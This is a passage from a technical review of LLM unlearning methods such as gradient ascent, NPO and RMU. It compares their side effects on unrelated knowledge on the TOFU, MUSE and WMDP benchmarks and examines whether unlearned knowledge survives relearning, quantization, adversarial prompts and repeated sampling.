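Someone who asks a company to erase their data can list what they want removed, but can't see which of those facts the model learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, studied what happens when the list includes facts the model never learned. They took 15 questions about each of 20 TOFU authors, and Llama-2-7B learned the answers to ten of them per author. The forget set contained either five of those ten, or the same five plus the five the model had never seen.

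After 60 steps of GA, the average token probabilities were:

| Answers | Before unlearning | Known facts only | Known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known, same authors, not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other fictitious authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts to the forget set hardly changed how much the model forgot, but it damaged the model's knowledge of other authors much more. The damage was less visible in the model's written answers, whose word overlap with the correct answers about other authors fell to 0.61, compared with 0.64 when the forget set held only known facts.

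Much of the damage occurs because GA pushes hardest on tokens the model already considers unlikely. Facts the model doesn't know can therefore dominate the update from the first step, even though there is nothing to forget. Kim and colleagues also found that the gradient from unknown facts overlapped with the gradient from the retain set much more than the gradient from known facts did. They suggest that the update changes general knowledge instead because it has no stored fact to act on.

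Unlearning requests can also be too narrow. When the forget set covered only five known facts per author, the score on other facts about the same authors fell to 0.624, almost the same as the score on facts about different authors. The forgetting did not spread specifically to other facts about the same author.

However, unlearning can cause serious damage even when the model knows every fact in the forget set. In the paper's main TOFU experiment, the model had learned every fact in the original forget set, but GA still cut the average token probability on the retain set from 0.989 to 0.331, and NPO cut it to 0.353. A mismatched forget set adds to the damage caused by overlap between facts the model does know.

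The gradient analysis covers only GA. NPO should have a similar weakness at first, because its weight starts at 1 for every answer, however unlikely. The weakness should be smaller in SimNPO and weighted gradient ascent, because they give little weight to answers that are already unlikely.

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues compared two forget sets. They built one by asking a model to recall facts about each author, and 91% of what it produced was outside what the model had been taught. A more careful procedure, which kept only answers the model gave consistently, reduced this to 54%. Under NPO, the more careful set raised the average token probability on the retain set from 0.454 to 0.681. The improvement was smaller under GA, from 0.527 to 0.621, and there was practically none with training on refusals. But refusal training had already made the model refuse nearly everything,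 so this doesn't show that the choice of forget set has no effect on that method. The comparison is also limited because the two sets differed in size and in how much the model forgot, and the paper has no results for representation-level methods.

### How the model first learned the facts

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same invented facts in different ways and then tried to remove some of them. One dataset contained 862 facts about the lives and families of 100 fictitious people, and the other was based on TOFU. During unlearning, the researchers plotted the knowledge remaining outside the forget set against the knowledge remaining inside it. They scaled both to start at one and calculated the area under the curve. A value of 0.5 means the model lost both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and higher values are better.

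The results for GA, with one new wording of each fact in the forget set, were:

| How the model learned the facts | Llama-2-7B, life and family facts | Gemma-2-2B, life and family facts | Llama-2-7B, TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three wordings, only for facts to forget | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three wordings, only for facts to keep | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
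| Three wordings for all facts | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages mixing facts to forget and keep | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Passages to be forgotten whole | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mixed passages, one fact per sentence | 0.61 | 0.57 | not tested |

Facts were harder to remove selectively if the model had learned them in several wordings. But varying the wording of all the facts generally made selective removal easier, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better-organized knowledge. Three wordings also meant three times as many training examples for each fact, so repetition may explain part of the effect.

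Passages that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep caused the greatest difficulty. On the life and family facts, GA removed both kinds about equally fast. Putting each fact in its own sentence largely solved the problem, even though the facts stayed in the same passage. The researchers suggest that intertwined wording leads a model to learn the facts together, perhaps by attaching all of them to the person's name.

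Adding a retain loss, which trains the model on the facts to be kept, didn't reliably help. With GradDiff, which uses such a loss, mixed passages on Llama-2-7B scored 0.56 on the life and family facts and 0.47 on TOFU. Task vectors had similar problems. Wu and colleagues tested no preference-based or representation-level method, so their results don't show whether NPO or RMU would separate such facts better.

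They also studied only facts that models had learned in fine-tuning. If the same holds for pretraining, TOFU may make selective forgetting look easier than it is, because models learn each of its answers as a separate example, whereas a Wikipedia biography usually puts a person's birthplace, family and career in the same few paragraphs.

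## Which methods damage unrelated knowledge most?

Plain gradient ascent (GA) usually does the most damage. How the other methods compare depends on whether one tests knowledge close to the forget set or general abilities. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) can destroy harmless knowledge in the target's field while leaving general abilities almost intact. Negative preference optimization (NPO) more often harms the model's ability to write sensible text on any subject. These tendencies have large exceptions, because the same method can score very differently in two studies of the same model.

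### Neighbouring facts

Fan and colleagues ran NPO and RMU on MUSE's Harry Potter task and measured word overlap with the correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On the encyclopedia questions, which the model should still answer, NPO scored 55.3 and RMU 59.6, so RMU preserved slightly more unrelated knowledge. On questions about the novels, NPO scored 2.1 and RMU 24.4. RMU also came closer to the right amount of forgetting, since the retain-only model in the MUSE paper scored 28.9 on these questions.

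A gap of four points means little on this benchmark. In the SimNPO paper, NPO scored 23.7 on the encyclopedia questions, less than half of its score here. How a team sets up NPO therefore seems to matter more for neighbouring facts than whether it chooses NPO or RMU. Wei and colleagues also found no clear winner on real-world facts among GA, NPO and a method similar to gradient difference (GradDiff), though they did not test RMU.

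### The same field

MMLU is a weak test of damage to knowledge closely related to the unlearned material, because few of its questions concern microbiology or computer security. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) built a test of this related knowledge. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories per domain and write four harmless questions for each category, which gave 100 on biology and 100 on cybersecurity. The biology questions cover topics such as protein structure, evolutionary history and diagnosis, and avoid protocols for producing pathogens. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.

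The table shows the percentage of correct answers after unlearning. "Boundary" stands for the new harmless biology questions.

| Method | Zephyr-7B: WMDP biology | Zephyr-7B: boundary | Zephyr-7B: MMLU | Llama-3-8B: WMDP biology | Llama-3-8B: boundary | Llama-3-8B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 65.9 | 98 | 58.7 | 69.1 | 100 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 47 | 57.6 | 25.0 | 26 | 40.2 |
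| NPO | 25.3 | 26 | 42.3 | 29.5 | 36 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 67 | 47.4 | 26.1 | 29 | 37.1 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 28 | 52.8 | 33.2 | 48 | 53.9 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 36 | 52.7 | 27.4 | 38 | 53.8 |

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to imitate the output it gives when prompted to act as a novice, and Fan and colleagues count it among the refusal methods. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that overlaps with the gradients of retain examples.

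On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy by one point on MMLU overall and three points on its high-school and college biology questions, but by 51 points on the boundary questions. Measured above the 25% expected from guessing, RMU removed 84% of the model's hazardous knowledge and 70% of its harmless knowledge in the same field. RMU was therefore not very selective, even though its MMLU results suggest almost no side effects.

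The other methods were no more selective. On Zephyr-7B, the five methods rank in the same order on the boundary questions as on WMDP in both biology and cybersecurity, so the methods that forgot more also lost more harmless knowledge. On Llama-3-8B, only one adjacent pair of methods swaps places in each domain. How much harmless knowledge a method lost within the target's field therefore seems to depend mostly on how strongly it forgot.

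The methods differ more clearly on MMLU. On Zephyr-7B, NPO and ELM reduced WMDP accuracy to similar levels (25.3% and 26.6%) and did about equal damage on the boundary questions, but NPO lowered the MMLU score by 16 points and ELM by only six. RMU and OrthoGrad also removed about equal amounts of the target knowledge, but RMU lowered the MMLU score by one point and OrthoGrad by six.

RMU's advantage disappeared on Llama-3-8B, where the model's MMLU score fell by 20 points. In the cybersecurity run it fell by 37 points, to below chance. Tuning probably explains much of this reversal. For Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues used the weights that RMU's developers released. For Llama-3-8B, they searched for settings themselves and chose target lengths of 30 and 100, versus 6.5 in the original Zephyr-7B run. Longer targets strengthen RMU's forgetting but also increase its side effects.

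Both original models answered nearly all of the boundary questions correctly, so the questions are also easier than the label "expert-level" suggests. With 100 questions, the margin of error is up to ten points either way, so the test can detect a collapse in accuracy but not the difference between NPO's 26% and ELM's 28%.

When Diamant and colleagues put other boundary questions and their answers before each test question, ELM's score on Zephyr-7B rose from 28% to 93%, so some of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the model. The same examples lowered the other methods' scores. SimNPO fell from 67% to 25%, and RMU fell from 47% to 25%. A longer prompt on the subject evidently disrupted these models more than a single question did, so SimNPO's lead on Zephyr-7B depended on short prompts.

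### Questions that a model can no longer answer

A fixed set of questions can only detect damage to the knowledge it tests. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for damage automatically. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

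The search for damaged knowledge starts with topics close to the forget set. A language model extracts keywords from each forget-set text and writes harmless questions about them. If a text explains how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the questions might be about mixing ingredients in cooking or ordinary uses of either chemical.

To find more distant failures, Ko and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the unlearned model answers badly. An invalid question scores 0, one that produces gibberish scores the maximum of 10, and one that produces a poor but readable answer scores in between. Bonuses for variety discourage repetition. The researchers keep only questions with the maximum score, then remove invalid ones, near-duplicates and those answerable from the forget set.

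GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or nonsensical reply:

| Method | Average score on keyword questions | Keyword questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with a KL retain loss | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| GA with random answers and a retain loss | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5 → 51.2 |
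| NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The original models almost never scored 1. The second row shows the method of Yao, Xu and Liu, which also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful questions.

The search selected questions for producing gibberish, so the 82% to 99% failure rates do not describe ordinary use. They do show that the search can find hundreds of such questions. A model unlearned with GA repeated "here" when asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. The NPO model began a sensible answer about catching butterflies and then repeated "1. P". The RMU model produced disconnected fragments when asked how virology relates to other sciences.

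The first three rows are comparable in that all three methods unlearned the same 50 harmful samples from the same Mistral-7B model until a judge found no harmful answers. RMU's row is not comparable, because Ko and colleagues used the released Zephyr-7B model, which had unlearned WMDP's biology papers. Even within the first three rows, the ranking is uncertain. When Ko and colleagues repeated the second method with three random seeds, this time training all the weights, the average score on keyword questions was 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. The gap between NPO and that method is far smaller than this standard deviation. The worse result for GA with a KL retain loss agrees with other evidence, but could be partly chance.

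Removing the last few harmful answers did a lot of damage to knowledge near the target. At step 600 of one run with the second method, 4% of the model's answers to the harmful prompts were still harmful, and it scored 7.0 on the keyword questions, close to the original model's score. By step 740 the harmful answers had gone, but the score had fallen to 3.4. A comparison that stopped at 4% would have found hardly any damage near the target, although the search still found questions that the model could not answer.

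The subjects of the failures are more informative about the methods than the failure rates are. For RMU, almost all the questions the search found concerned viruses, vaccines, genetics and related research, although the search also started from questions about general Wikipedia articles. For GA and NPO, the failures extended to cooking, law, folklore and entertainment. The final filter removed 78% of the questions found for RMU, compared with 13% for GA with a KL retain loss. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the wide range of harmless biology in the papers used as the forget set.

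This suggests that RMU's damage stays closer to its target, but the forget sets could also explain the difference. The GA and NPO forget sets contained harmful questions with answers, so training on them may have damaged question answering in general. RMU may also have gaps elsewhere that the search missed, because a search that rewards failure will stay wherever failures are easiest to find.

### General knowledge

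*Beyond Forgetting* compares the methods' effects on MMLU after they unlearned WMDP from Zephyr-7B. It combines each loss with one of two retain losses that hold the model close to the original:

| Method | Points lost on MMLU |
|---|---|
| GA | 4 to 6 |
| DPO with refusals | 3.5 to 4 |
| Steering towards a chosen concept | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| NPO and SimNPO | about 1 to 2.5 |

(The paper gives the last range only indirectly, as 1 to 1.5 points less than concept steering.)

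GA again does the most damage, but the damage is small for a method known for collapse, probably in large part because of a strong retain loss. NPO and SimNPO appear to do the least. Yet on the same base model and benchmark, Diamant and colleagues measured drops of 16 points for NPO and 11 for SimNPO, using publicly released weights. NPO's drop differs by more than a factor of six between the two studies, while the methods in the table above differ by a few points at most. Results for other methods may vary as widely, so a ranking from one set of runs is weak evidence about the methods in general.

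Average scores also don't show which subjects are damaged. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, tried to identify them by *model diffing*, which compares a model's activations before and after a change. They ran an original model and its RMU version on the same 200 million tokens of general text. They then trained a small network to describe both sets of activations using a shared dictionary of about 100,000 features, with only about a hundred active at a time. If a feature is weaker in the unlearned model, RMU has probably suppressed whatever it represents.

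To find out what the feature represents, a language model reads the passages that activate it most and describes what they have in common. A final step reduces the description to a subject label. In an example from the paper, a description mentioning divine or supernatural beings becomes "religion".

On three models with between three and eight billion parameters, these labels predicted which MMLU subjects' scores had dropped with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random choices. GPT-4o, which chose the subjects that seemed related to the forget set, did much worse than the feature-based method. RMU therefore doesn't simply damage the subjects that common sense would place closest to biological weapons.

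The accuracy figures may not account for subjects wrongly named as affected. In the paper's other tests, each of the two simple baselines has an accuracy equal to the share of affected subjects it named. If the same holds here, Kassem and colleagues have shown that their method finds the affected subjects, but not that it leaves out the others. They also applied it only to RMU, so it is unknown whether the side effects of GA or NPO would be more widespread or harder to predict.

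### Instructions, arithmetic and writing

The broadest comparison of general skills is Fan and colleagues' study of twelve methods on WMDP. They start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with biosecurity text as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. Each method runs for 125 updates of four samples, with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00005 and retain weights between 1 and 5. The refusal methods need questions and answers, so they use a version of the forget set that GPT-4o rewrote in that form.

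The study tests both forgetting and utility in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The multiple-choice tests are WMDP for forgetting, and MMLU, TruthfulQA and a mathematics test for utility. The open-ended tests require the model to write its answer. For utility, these are IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

For open-ended forgetting, Fan and colleagues calculate an *entailment score*. A separate language model judges whether each answer implies the correct one, and the score is the percentage that do:

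| Method | Entailment score on WMDP |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70 |
| GradDiff | 3 |
| NPO | 2 |
| SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to resist relearning | 0 |
| RMU | 16 |
| Representation rerouting | 18 |
| RMU with adversarial training on activations | 21 |
| TAR (based on RMU, with training to resist tampering) | 0 |
| IDK+AP | 7 |
| DPO with refusals | 24 |
| ELM | 38 |

A larger judge and GPT-4o mini gave a very similar picture.

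By this measure, the group containing GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO forgets most, but a model that can only write gibberish also scores zero. In one example, NPO and RMU both changed a correct multiple-choice answer about RNA viruses to the same wrong letter. When asked to write the answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate". The RMU model's reply was grammatical at first but also made no sense.

NPO's low score came with a loss of utility. Fan and colleagues found that NPO kept about as much multiple-choice utility as RMU but did much worse at following instructions and at arithmetic. Among the families of methods, representation-level methods ranked first overall, refusal methods second, and the group containing GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO last. The best methods in these families were RMU, DPO with refusals, and SimNPO, respectively.

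However, the claim that NPO matches RMU on multiple-choice utility is doubtful. In the paper's appendix, NPO scores 46% on MMLU and RMU scores 60%, while their WMDP accuracy is almost the same (28% and 27%). *Beyond Forgetting* reports an MMLU score of 63.8% for the original model, so NPO lost about 18 points and RMU about four. The combined multiple-choice measure includes two other tests, which may have hidden the gap. If the appendix is representative, NPO damaged general knowledge as well as open-ended skills.

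Fan and colleagues examined the logits to see how NPO and RMU reach similar WMDP scores. NPO pushed the logits of all four answer letters down to nearly the same low value, while meaningless tokens had much higher logits. RMU left the logits closer to the original and mainly changed their order. This helps explain why a multiple-choice test can miss NPO's damage. The test compares only the four letters, so the score does not reflect that the model would have written something else.

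A method's family is only a rough guide to how much unrelated knowledge it damages, since the two better families each include a method that did badly. Among representation-level methods, TAR lost far more open-ended utility than RMU, on which it builds. Among preference-based methods, DPO with refusals stayed close to the original model on instruction-following and arithmetic, but IDK+AP had the worst overall balance between forgetting and utility of all twelve methods.

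That last result is the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues found on TOFU, where IDK+AP preserved utility and DPO made the model refuse almost everything. The retain data may explain the difference, because IDK+AP's retain loss needs questions with correct answers and Wikitext does not consist of questions. Fan and colleagues instead attribute the result to IDK+AP's likelihood loss, which they say enforces refusals too strictly. Training briefly with DPO before switching to IDK+AP preserved more utility. This supports their explanation, but a gentler start might also help when the retain data is poor.

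Differences in forgetting strength could also explain part of the family ranking, because NPO and SimNPO forgot more than RMU in the open-ended test. To check this, Fan and colleagues varied the settings of RMU, SimNPO and DPO and plotted forgetting against utility. At reasonable levels of utility, RMU forgot more than the other two. SimNPO could forget more than RMU, but only by losing more utility. This comparison is better evidence for RMU than the ranking at fixed settings, though it comes from one model and one forget set.

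### Ordinary words in unrelated text

Damage to writing should be visible in the probabilities of ordinary words. A model that has to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should give the word "carpenter" a lower probability in answers about him and nowhere else. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured this damage for NPO in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*. They made a model unlearn twenty TOFU authors, then compared it with a retain-only model on 100 Wikipedia passages. For each token in the passages that also occurs in the forget set, they subtracted the retain-only model's probability from the unlearned model's.

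After NPO, the average difference was −0.12, a large shift for text unrelated to the forgotten authors. It would reduce a typical word's probability from 0.80 to 0.68, for example. Many tokens fell much further, from near certainty to practically zero. The paper's own method, which trains the model on selected answers it generated instead of penalizing the correct ones, produced no average shift.

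This supports the argument of Zhang, Qian and colleagues that unlearning penalizes common words along with the facts, but a general loss of confidence would also lower these probabilities. Comparing them with the probabilities of words absent from the forget set would distinguish the two explanations. Scholten and colleagues tested no other existing method this way, so it's unclear whether NPO is unusual. GA would probably do at least as much harm, since its penalty doesn't fade.

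The quality of written answers depends strongly on the benchmark. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) scores retained answers for readability, specificity and logic. The readability scores were:

| Method | WMDP biology | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| GA | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| NPO | 1.7 | 4.1 |
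| Training on refusals | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| RMU | 7.2 | 3.1 |

On WMDP, the order is the same as in Fan and colleagues' comparison of method families, and the gaps are very large. Weighted gradient ascent, which avoided collapse on TOFU, collapsed here. On the Harry Potter books, the methods are much closer together and RMU has no advantage. RMU outscored the original model on WMDP, and every method did so on the books. Unlearning is unlikely to have made the models better writers, so the scores probably reflect something besides preserved ability. They are useful for detecting collapse but not for comparing methods with similar scores.

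Representation-level methods can also damage general skills without a matching loss on MMLU. *Beyond Forgetting* unlearned WMDP from Mistral-7B by adding a fixed random vector to its activations, then asked the model whether film reviews were positive or negative. On positive reviews, 93% of its answers were neither, whereas the original model always gave a valid answer. The drop in MMLU accuracy, from 59.6% to 51.3%, was substantial but much smaller. Another model unlearned with a random vector gave almost no invalid answers on negative reviews and scored 55.9% on MMLU, so the failure was probably specific to the first run.

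### Why did RMU keep the least utility on TOFU?

RMU did well on WMDP but kept the least utility of eight methods in the TOFU comparison by Dorna and colleagues. Part of this apparent conflict comes from their utility score, which falls when the model gives nonsense answers about the forgotten authors. Such answers are a problem for a company that deploys the model, but they aren't damage to unrelated knowledge.

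RMU also has an easier task on WMDP than on TOFU. WMDP's forget set contains scientific papers and its retain set contains encyclopedia articles. Their vocabulary differs so much that training can easily find weight changes that move the forget set's activations and leave the retain set's in place. TOFU's forget and retain sets both contain short answers about invented authors, written by the same model from the same kind of prompt. Their activations are probably very similar, so an update that pushes the forget set's activations towards the random target will tend to move the retain set's as well.

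This explanation fits results for knowledge at several distances from the target. In Wang, Han and colleagues' TOFU experiments, RMU removed almost all knowledge of the other authors. On Zephyr-7B, it badly damaged knowledge of harmless virology but barely affected MMLU. The explanation also predicts that RMU should preserve knowledge that looks unlike the forget set, such as school mathematics and formatting instructions.

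But RMU kept as much TOFU utility as NPO in Gupta and colleagues' tests, so similarity between the two sets doesn't make the damage inevitable. Tuning may matter too, because both studies in which RMU did badly on TOFU may have used a low retain weight. A low weight can't be the whole explanation, since Fan and colleagues used weights of 5 or less and still kept RMU's MMLU score at 60%. But the weight could matter more on TOFU, where the retain loss has to separate much more similar texts.

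A similar caution applies to GA. When Wang, Han and colleagues compared methods at equal utility on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, GA with a KL retain loss produced at least as much forgetting as NPO. No comparison on WMDP has matched GradDiff and NPO for utility, so GradDiff's readability score of zero may reflect poor settings as much as a weakness of the method.

### Damage by family

The table combines these results with the earlier TOFU experiments. "Thin" marks cells that rest on a single study or on very few methods.

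| Type of damage | GA and GradDiff | NPO and SimNPO | Refusal methods | RMU and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring facts | Severe for plain GA; moderate with a well-tuned retain loss | Moderate, but varies greatly with setup | Often severe, because the model refuses too much; mild with careful tuning | Mild on Harry Potter; from mild to severe on TOFU |
| Harmless knowledge in the same field | Severe (thin) | Severe when forgetting is strong | Severe for ELM, though examples in the prompt can restore it (thin) | Severe when forgetting is strong |
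| General knowledge (MMLU) | 4 to 6 points for GA with a strong retain loss; collapse without one | From about 1 to 18 points | About 4 points for DPO and 6 for ELM (thin) | Usually 1 to 4 points; 20 or more in badly tuned runs |
| Instructions and arithmetic | Large losses (thin) | Large losses (thin) | Small for DPO, large for IDK+AP (thin) | Small for RMU, larger for TAR (thin) |
| Fluent text on unrelated subjects | Gibberish is common | Sometimes garbled; ordinary words become less likely (thin) | Mostly refusals where the method fails (thin) | Usually fluent, with occasional failures (thin) |

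## Is the knowledge removed or only hidden, and does that depend on the method?

A model can stop stating a fact while keeping most of what produced it. IDK+AP, for instance, taught a model to refuse, but the model still gave the old answers much of their earlier probability. A low score on the forget set can therefore mean that the model has lost the fact, that it still holds the fact but doesn't output it, or that it is too damaged to write a readable answer.

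Whether a method removes knowledge or only hides it affects the comparison of side effects. Hiding a fact probably takes smaller changes than removing it, and smaller changes do less harm elsewhere. RMU trains the MLPs of only three layers, so its usually small loss on MMLU may partly reflect how little of the model it changes. A method can also appear to have removed knowledge when it has only damaged the model, because most attempts to recover knowledge from a model that writes nonsense will fail.

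### Retraining on related and unrelated text

Relearning is the return of forgotten knowledge when an unlearned model is trained further. Fan and colleagues trained their twelve unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct further in two ways, then repeated the WMDP biosecurity tests. The first used the forget set for 100 updates of four samples each, nearly as much training as the unlearning, which took 125 updates of the same size. The second used 250 updates of 32 samples each from unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics and judging the sentiment of sentences.

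Training on the forget set and training on unrelated data both weakened the unlearning, but training on the forget set weakened it more. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO generally held up better than RMU, representation rerouting, ELM and DPO with refusals. This order could reverse after unrelated training. For example, RMU then held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. Among the refusal methods, DPO with refusals was the most resistant to unrelated training, but it had no consistent advantage after training on the forget set.

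The way each method changes the model may explain the reversal. NPO's collapsed logits favour meaningless tokens, and training on almost any task with sensible answers should partly repair that. RMU mainly disrupts activations on forget-set text. Mathematics problems rarely resemble that text, so unrelated training is unlikely to undo the disruption, whereas training on the forget set acts on exactly those activations.

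TAR and two NPO variants designed to resist relearning improved on the ordinary methods under both kinds of training. One of the NPO variants had an advantage because its unlearning stage already included the mathematics problems later used as unrelated training. RMU with adversarial training on activations did not consistently improve on plain RMU.

GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO also resisted adversarial prompts better than the representation-level methods did. Fan and colleagues suggest that this may be because these methods damage the model's ability to generate text, which would stop it from revealing anything sensitive. The refusal methods varied widely. ELM barely resisted these prompts, while IDK+AP kept almost all of its forgetting.

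Across the twelve methods, resistance to adversarial prompts correlated more strongly with resistance to forget-set training than with resistance to unrelated training. The NPO model had lost more general knowledge than the RMU model, which may be why it relearned less. Tracking how quickly each model regains its general abilities during retraining would help distinguish slow relearning from general damage.

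### Reduced numerical precision

Companies often quantize models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and this can cancel small changes. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so quantization erases the change. It can therefore undo unlearning by a method that makes many tiny changes.

Fan and colleagues report these scores for NPO and RMU:

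| Test | Method | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter: questions on the novels | NPO | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.3 |
| Harry Potter: questions on the novels | RMU | 24.4 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| Harry Potter: questions to keep | NPO | 55.3 | 52.9 | 48.8 |
| Harry Potter: questions to keep | RMU | 59.6 | 55.8 | 25.8 |
| WMDP biosecurity accuracy | NPO | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| WMDP biosecurity accuracy | RMU | 27% | 27% | 26% |
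| MMLU accuracy | NPO | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| MMLU accuracy | RMU | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Quantization raised NPO's score from 2.1 to 30.3, about the level of MUSE's retain-only model (28.9). It may therefore have mostly reversed NPO's over-forgetting, and the score alone doesn't show that the model recovered anything specific to the novels. The increase does show that much of the suppression was fragile.

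RMU's drop from 24.4 to 8.2 overstates the forgetting, because the model also lost more than half of its score on the questions it should still answer. Fan and colleagues warn about this and recommend reading any result after quantization together with the loss of utility.

On WMDP, neither method's forgetting weakened after quantization. In the comparison of all twelve methods, quantization barely affected the group that includes GradDiff and NPO. Models trained with representation-level and refusal methods lost accuracy on both WMDP and MMLU, and lost more on MMLU. Fan and colleagues conclude that unlearning a field of knowledge survives quantization better than unlearning particular texts. That is plausible, but the detailed comparison covers only two methods and one benchmark for each kind of unlearning, and the size of the weight changes could explain the results equally well.

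### Recovery rates on fictional authors

Gupta and colleagues used four methods to unlearn two TOFU authors from a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Three of the four had forget quality above 0.9 on this task. The team then tested each method by applying eight types of adversarial prompt to the same 40 questions, which gave 320 responses per method.

| Method | Average recovery rate | Range across prompt types |
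|---|---|---|
| NPO | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 74.7% | 50–85% |
| AltPO | 75.3% | 45–90% |
| RMU | 84.3% | 70–95% |
| No unlearning | 87.5% | not reported |

The first three methods are practically tied, since NPO and AltPO differ by only eight responses out of 320. RMU's count is 37 responses higher than NPO's, and its rate was the highest of the four for five of the eight prompt types. This is some evidence that RMU hides knowledge less well, but all the responses concern 40 facts about two people in one small model.

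The scoring adds more uncertainty. A language model judge rated from 0 to 1 how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. A human annotator checked ten cases and agreed with the judge in seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a fabricated answer as a recovery. One SimNPO response gave the wrong professions for an author's parents and still scored 0.739. In the third disagreement, a correct answer scored 0.190 and didn't count. The researchers picked the ten cases to cover different methods and scores, so the audit can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

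Mistaking fluent false answers for recoveries is a serious problem on TOFU because a retain-only model writes such answers too. Gupta and colleagues don't report a recovery rate for such a model. If that rate were 10%, the figures above would show that unlearning had removed very little, but they would be much weaker evidence of this if it were 60%.

Some responses are stronger evidence than others that the knowledge remains. In the study's main example, a SimNPO model correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which anyone might guess from the surname. An NPO model repeated a long sentence about another author's parents word for word, which can only have come from training. None of the three RMU responses in the audit clearly revealed the unlearned fact, although RMU had the highest recovery rate.

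Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages without making them adversarial. Only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks, and the four methods hardly differed. The low rate is surprising, because Sondej and Yang found that the update for an English sentence overlapped little with the update for the same fact in some other languages. The test may have missed leaks, because a response had to share words with a reference answer to count as one. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic or Japanese would share hardly any words with them.

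### Repeated sampling

Benchmarks usually score one answer per question, often the one a model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Deployed chatbots normally draw each token at random according to its probability, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. *Leak@k* (2025) measures what this reveals. If $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ sampled answers to the same question, then

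$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_1,\dots,s_k)\right]$$

In the simplest case, each answer leaks the whole fact with probability $p$ and otherwise leaks nothing, so the measure for $k$ sampled answers is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.02$, this is 0.02 for one sample, 0.18 for ten and 0.64 for fifty. In the paper's tests on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, knowledge that seemed gone from the most likely answer kept resurfacing under ordinary sampling for almost all the unlearning methods.

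Refusal methods should be especially vulnerable to sampling, because a sampled response that doesn't open with a refusal may give the old answer. NPO lowers the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so one unusual first token should be less likely to lead to the full answer.

Repeated sampling also produces lucky guesses. A model that had never encountered Carmen Montenegro but gave her genre a probability of 0.05 on each attempt would have a 0.92 probability of naming it at least once in fifty attempts. For genres, birthplaces and yes-or-no questions, leak@k therefore needs a retain-only model for comparison. The comparison matters less for invented book titles.

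### Measuring depth with activation patching

All these tests depend on the text or scores the model outputs. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test whether the activations inside an unlearned model still carry the fact. They give the same question and answer to the original and unlearned models. At one layer, they replace the original model's activations with the unlearned model's at the positions that predict the key words of the answer. The original model's remaining layers then finish the computation.

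If the inserted activations still carry the fact, the original model keeps giving the answer a high probability; otherwise, the probability falls. The researchers first insert activations from a retain-only model to find out how far it should fall.

Let $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ be the average drop in the log-probability of the key words when the activations at layer $l$ come from the retain-only model, and $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ the drop when they come from the unlearned model. The *unlearning depth score* (UDS) for one answer is

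$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \min\left(\max(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}},0),\,\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}}$$

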